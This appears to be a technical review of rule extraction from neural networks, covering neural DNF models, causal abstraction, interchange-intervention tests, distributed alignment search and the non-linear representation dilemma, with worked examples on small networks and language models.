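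- **Proximal regularization** adds a penalty that is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, and another that favors small weights. It also always ends with integers, but often sets so many weights to zero that the network gives the same answer for every case.

Leandro also adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the layer's output. The unit that combines them has two weights of 1, so it is always an AND when its bias is −1 and an OR when its bias is 0. Levenberg–Marquardt training on heart disease data reached integers in nine of ten trials with these shortcuts and in none without them.

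The clearest success was on MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots. In one trial, the network crystallized after six steps, and its formula was

NOT (body shape OR jacket color).

The names presumably stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket. The formula is short, describes the network exactly for on/off inputs, and is right for 97.2 percent of the 432 test cases. But this trial was unusually good. All ten trials crystallized, and their average accuracy was 71.4 percent.

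The remaining 2.8 percent more likely comes from an incomplete formula than from wrong labels in the data, the cause Leandro gives. In the standard definition of MONK-3, a robot with a green jacket and a sword also belongs to the class, whatever its body shape. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 (2.8 percent) have an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword.

Results on real data were weaker. Levenberg–Marquardt training never reached integers on a breast cancer data set with 228 training cases, so it produced no formula. On a mushroom data set with 111 input features, all three methods were right only about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

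For heart disease, Leandro presents a formula that uses five of 22 features and is 85 percent accurate. It came from proximal regularization, but all ten trials of that method in the paper's main comparison were 60 percent accurate, the share of the larger class, so the formula does not seem to come from those trials. It is short enough to read, but a doctor would need to know that "AND" has an unusual meaning, in which two conditions that are each true to degree 0.5 combine to 0, or completely false.

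### Neural DNF models

Neural DNF models are networks structured as a set of rules. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which means several ANDs joined by OR. Each first-layer unit acts as an AND and represents the conditions of one rule, and each second-layer unit acts as an OR and represents a conclusion.

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, use inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. The bias of an AND unit is not learned separately but follows from the weights:

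bias = largest absolute weight − sum of all absolute weights

With three weights of 6, the bias is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three inputs are true, the sum is 18 − 12 = 6 and the unit is on. If one is false, the sum is 6 − 12 = −6 and the unit is off. After training, the program sets small weights to 0 and the others to 6 or −6, and translates each unit into a rule.

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo tested this on bird species described by attributes such as crown color. One rule was IF the crown is white THEN Laysan albatross. The network identified every species correctly, even when there were 200, but the researchers had made the task easier by giving all birds of the same species the same attributes. The extracted rules scored 1 for up to 20 species, meaning that they always named exactly the right species. Their score fell to 0.933 for 25 species, 0.636 for 50 and 0.225 for 200.

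Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, explain part of this loss with an AND unit that has weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and a bias of −12. If all five weights become 6 or −6, the resulting rule is

IF NOT a₁ AND NOT a₂ AND NOT a₃ AND a₄ AND NOT a₅.

When a₁ and a₅ are false, the original unit is on if at least two of the other three conditions hold, since one failure lowers the sum from 6 to 2 and a second lowers it to −2. The rule is therefore sound, but it covers only one of the four cases in which the unit is on. Setting the three small weights to 0 gives IF NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅, which covers all four cases but also four in which the unit is off.

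Replacing the unit with three units, one for each pair of the small conditions, solves this problem. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues prove that such a replacement always exists for on/off inputs. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the old method lowered the F1 score by 0.316 and the new one by 0.029. The drop was also smaller with the new method on eight of the other nine data sets.

The average number of rules ranged from about 4 to 48, usually with two to four conditions per rule. On one set of US health data, the method produced about 28 rules, while an ordinary decision tree with a similar F1 score had more than 31,000 branches. However, the time needed to split a unit grows exponentially with its number of inputs, so the method works best when training leaves each unit with few connections.

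The translation is exact only for the first layer. The OR units receive graded outputs from the AND units, and training can make use of the intermediate values. In one of the paper's examples, two AND units output −0.52 and 0.54, and the OR unit that combines them is on. Rounding these outputs to −1 and 1, as the rules require, turns the OR unit off.

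## Testing whether the network computes by the rule's steps

A proof that a rule has no exceptions covers every input, but as networks A and B showed, it does not show how the network gets from the input to the answer. Researchers often look inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, although the word means nothing to the pond. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal values and observe the effect on the output.

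### Swapping a step

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and the algorithm proposed to explain it as causal models, which are sets of variables with a function that computes each variable from others. The algorithm has a few variables with known meanings, while the network has many whose meanings are unknown. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units in the network and states how to read the variable's value from them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching units in the network. The alignment is part of the claim because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

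The usual test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input (the source).

One candidate algorithm for network B sets m to true when a and b are both on, and fires if m is true or if c is on together with a or b. We align m with the hidden unit h1. The base input is 1, 1, 0 and the source input is 0, 1, 0.

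- **Algorithm:** m is false for the source. With m false and c off, the output should change from 1 to 0.
- **Network B:** h1 is 0 for the source. On the base, h2 is already off because c is off. With h1 replaced by 0, the output unit receives nothing and its output changes from 1 to 0.

The prediction holds. Network A has no hidden unit to replace. Its only internal value is the sum, and replacing that replaces the whole answer. For example, if the base is 1, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 0, m is false for both, so the algorithm predicts that the output stays at 1. But replacing A's sum of 2 with 0 changes its output to 0.

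Researchers summarize many such tests as a percentage:

interchange-intervention accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried)

Eight inputs make 64 pairs of base and source. With m aligned to h1, network B and the algorithm agree on all 64 swaps. A different algorithm, with the step "a AND c" aligned to h2, can also be right on all eight inputs, but it agrees with the network on 54 of the 64 swaps, or 84 percent. For example, when the base is 0, 0, 0 and the source is 0, 1, 1, h2 is on for the source, so the network outputs 1, but "a AND c" is false for the source, so the algorithm predicts 0.

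Interchange-intervention accuracy, like fidelity, means little without a baseline. In both algorithms, 50 of the 64 swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a unit that the network ignored completely would score 78 percent. A score of 84 percent is only six points higher.

### Steps spread over several units

Training often spreads a feature over many units, as Craven noted, and then there is no single unit to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that outputs "true" when two inputs are both on:

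h1 = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h2 = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output is true if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The proposed algorithm stores each input as a separate step and then joins the two with AND. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first step with the source's should make the output true. But if we align that step with h1, the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false.

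The two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. We can then replace the first coordinate with the source's and rotate forward again. The sum is now 1.88 and the output is true. The network does contain the rule's step, in a direction that runs across both hidden units.

Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. It trains only the rotation, leaving the network and the algorithm unchanged. For each pair of inputs, it swaps some of the rotated coordinates in the network, calculates what the algorithm would output after the corresponding swap, and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to that answer.

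Geiger and colleagues tested the method on hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. People might solve it by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgments. A network with three hidden layers had learned the task perfectly. The best interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm with both judgments as steps was:

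| Search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Trying groups of neighboring units | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Single units closest to the learned directions | 73% | 56% | 48% |

Someone searching only individual units would have concluded that the network does not evaluate the pairs separately. An alternative algorithm that stores only the first object never scored above 55 percent, and guessing gives about 50 percent. These scores come from the data used to train the rotation, so they do not show whether the alignment holds for other inputs.

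A step can also be misnamed even when its alignment scores highly. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a perfect alignment for the step "the first word implies the second". But a second rotation could split this step almost perfectly into two parts that identified the two words, so the network was storing the words separately and had not yet compared them. The same check failed to split the equality judgments in the other network, which is evidence that those were real judgments.

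### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction does not require the map between hidden values and steps to be a rotation. It could be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
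2. No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
3. In every layer, some combination of values leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second if their values have unlimited precision.

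Such a map exists, for example, when network A has three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output unit that adds them up as before. Nothing before the output computes "a AND b". The hidden units can hold any real numbers, but the eight inputs produce only eight combinations of values. After a swap, the map has to turn "m from the source, everything else from the base" back into hidden values. It can use an unused combination with a low sum, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, for every swap that should switch the output off, and one with a high sum, such as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, for every swap that should switch it on. The network's output then always matches the algorithm's, because the map already encodes the correct output for each swap.

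The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps, using reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. The earlier finding that the network compares the items in each pair in its first layer therefore depended on restricting the maps to rotations. The trained maps still scored more than 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

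The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm's only step records the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four models learned this task, but with a flexible map, untrained models of all four sizes reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

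The algorithm that only stores the first object was harder to fit. On hierarchical equality, it stayed near 50 percent even with flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

The non-linear representation dilemma concerns which maps researchers allow between a network's internal states and a rule's steps. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss steps that the network stores in a more complicated way. But if they allow any map, they can find any step in any network, so even a perfect score isn't evidence that the network computes by those steps.

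### Many algorithms in one network

Even with simple maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to search through groups of units and ways of dividing the units' values into true and false. They tested two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical operations and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

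They also worked in the opposite direction, first searching for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then looking for a logical reading of each unit. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity.

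Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different units. A difference in location matters less to someone who wants rules, since the rules are the same. The two algorithms for XOR are more troubling, because they describe different intermediate steps and both passed the test.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of the same network may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control it. A user who wants to know which steps the network actually takes needs a stricter test. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

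### Restricting the map

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, including rotations. This assumes that networks store each step along a direction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite a small recurrent network that breaks this assumption by using the size of a number to record a symbol's position in a sequence. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not cover linear maps, and in the largest Pythia model these maps came close to a perfect score only after the model had learned the task.

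*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), however, showed that linear maps can also find steps that a network does not take. Suppose a language model's hidden state contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 if the sentence's subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, makes the next verb singular if negative and plural if positive. In sentences about one person, n is −1.

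The same state can also be described by g and n − g, which is a linear change of coordinates. For a sentence about a man, g is −1 and n − g is 0. If we replace g with +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep n − g at 0, converting back gives n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap seems to confirm the rule IF the subject is a woman THEN the verb is plural, although gender has no effect on the verb in this model. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

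*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and its hidden states are separated clearly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments on a Pythia model, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found this false rule about gender and verbs.

Addition is the more worrying case because the proposed step is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. If it carries the one, then replacing its carry for 27 + 64 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Tests using rotations had found no carry, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted changes.

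The researchers then moved the hidden state to many points along the two dimensions that the map used. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without. Moving along a second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten. For a step that a model does use, such as identifying whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions can be the same. The carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry should not do.

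Finally, they removed both dimensions from the model. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without these dimensions, though the drop is slightly larger than chance would explain. It may still use them normally, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also doesn't show whether Llama computes a carry somewhere else.

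### Other safeguards

Another reply is to penalize complicated maps. As the largest Pythia model learned to identify the right name, simpler and simpler maps could get a perfect score, so the complexity a map needs is informative. But this approach assumes that the network stores a step in a way that is simple by the researcher's measure. Sutter and colleagues point out that an earlier debate about probes also raised the question of how much complexity to allow and never settled it. A penalty would probably not exclude the false carry, whose map was barely more complicated than a rotation.

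Testing the map on new inputs is more informative, provided they differ enough from the training inputs. The flexible maps for Pythia worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A map that contains the answers for its training names cannot supply answers for names that were not in training. This test assumes that the network itself treats new and old names the same way.

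Geiger, Harding and Icard use this idea to answer the theorem. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in situations not used to find the alignment. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two judgments should also manage it with arrows. They cite work in which steps found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behavior on variants of a task. This standard is demanding, but an algorithm could predict a network's answers well in new situations and still describe steps that the network does not take.

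Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for hierarchical equality. Distributed alignment search did no better than chance on small random networks, but its scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. If a method scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score comes from the map rather than from what the network learned. This comparison assumes that the random network has no useful structure. The comparison would probably miss the false rule about gender, because that rule relies on a direction for singular and plural verbs that the model acquired in training.

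No single safeguard catches every failure. Testing on new names exposed the flexible maps, but the false carry also worked on held-out sums, and the researchers detected it only when they examined the two directions and removed them.

### Whether extracted rules should pass this test

In a July 2026 review, Sawant and Krejčí argue that rule extraction and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, solve different problems. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the algorithm the network carries out, while rule extraction often tests only whether a compact set of rules can summarize the network's behavior. They regard the two as complementary, so rules that describe the wrong steps could still succeed as a summary.

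*Causal Abstraction* treats agreement on outputs as the simplest case of its theory, in which the algorithm has only two variables, the input and the output. Under this view, a rule without intermediate steps is a smaller claim about the network than a chain of rules, and the same kind of test applies to both.

The second view fits the methods in the literature better. Trepan's trees mention only inputs and outputs, so it would be unfair to fault them for getting the steps wrong. But weight-based methods such as Towell and Shavlik's produce a rule for each hidden unit, and those rules can be right or wrong about the steps. Methods in mechanistic interpretability can also match only the outputs. Sawant and Krejčí discuss transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model with more readable features. A transcoder can predict the layer's output accurately while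 computing it in another way. One proposed remedy is to also train it to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input.

Some recent studies have changed a network's internals to test a readable description of it. Biloš and colleagues called their rules faithful only if they passed such a test, but they proposed the rules themselves instead of extracting them. Méloux and colleagues tested logical formulas, which are easy to rewrite as rules, but took them from a list of possible formulas. Huang and colleagues extracted their programs from transformers and simplified them by removing connections that barely affected the output. Removing a connection shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether the value it carries has the meaning given in the program.

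An interchange test of Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules would be straightforward. Their network has a unit called "minus 35", which stands for a match near that position in the DNA. A researcher could take a sequence that the network recognizes as a promoter, replace this unit's value with its value from a sequence without the match, and check whether the answer changes as the rules predict. Graded values, which the rules ignore, would show up as failed predictions. (Networks whose units are logical connectives by construction would pass automatically for on/off inputs.)

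Extracted rules have an advantage in such a test because the extraction method has already assigned each condition to a unit. The researcher therefore does not have to train a map, which could itself contain the answers or connect unrelated directions. But several algorithms passed the test in the XOR experiments, which also used no trained maps, so a different set of rules might do equally well on the same network.
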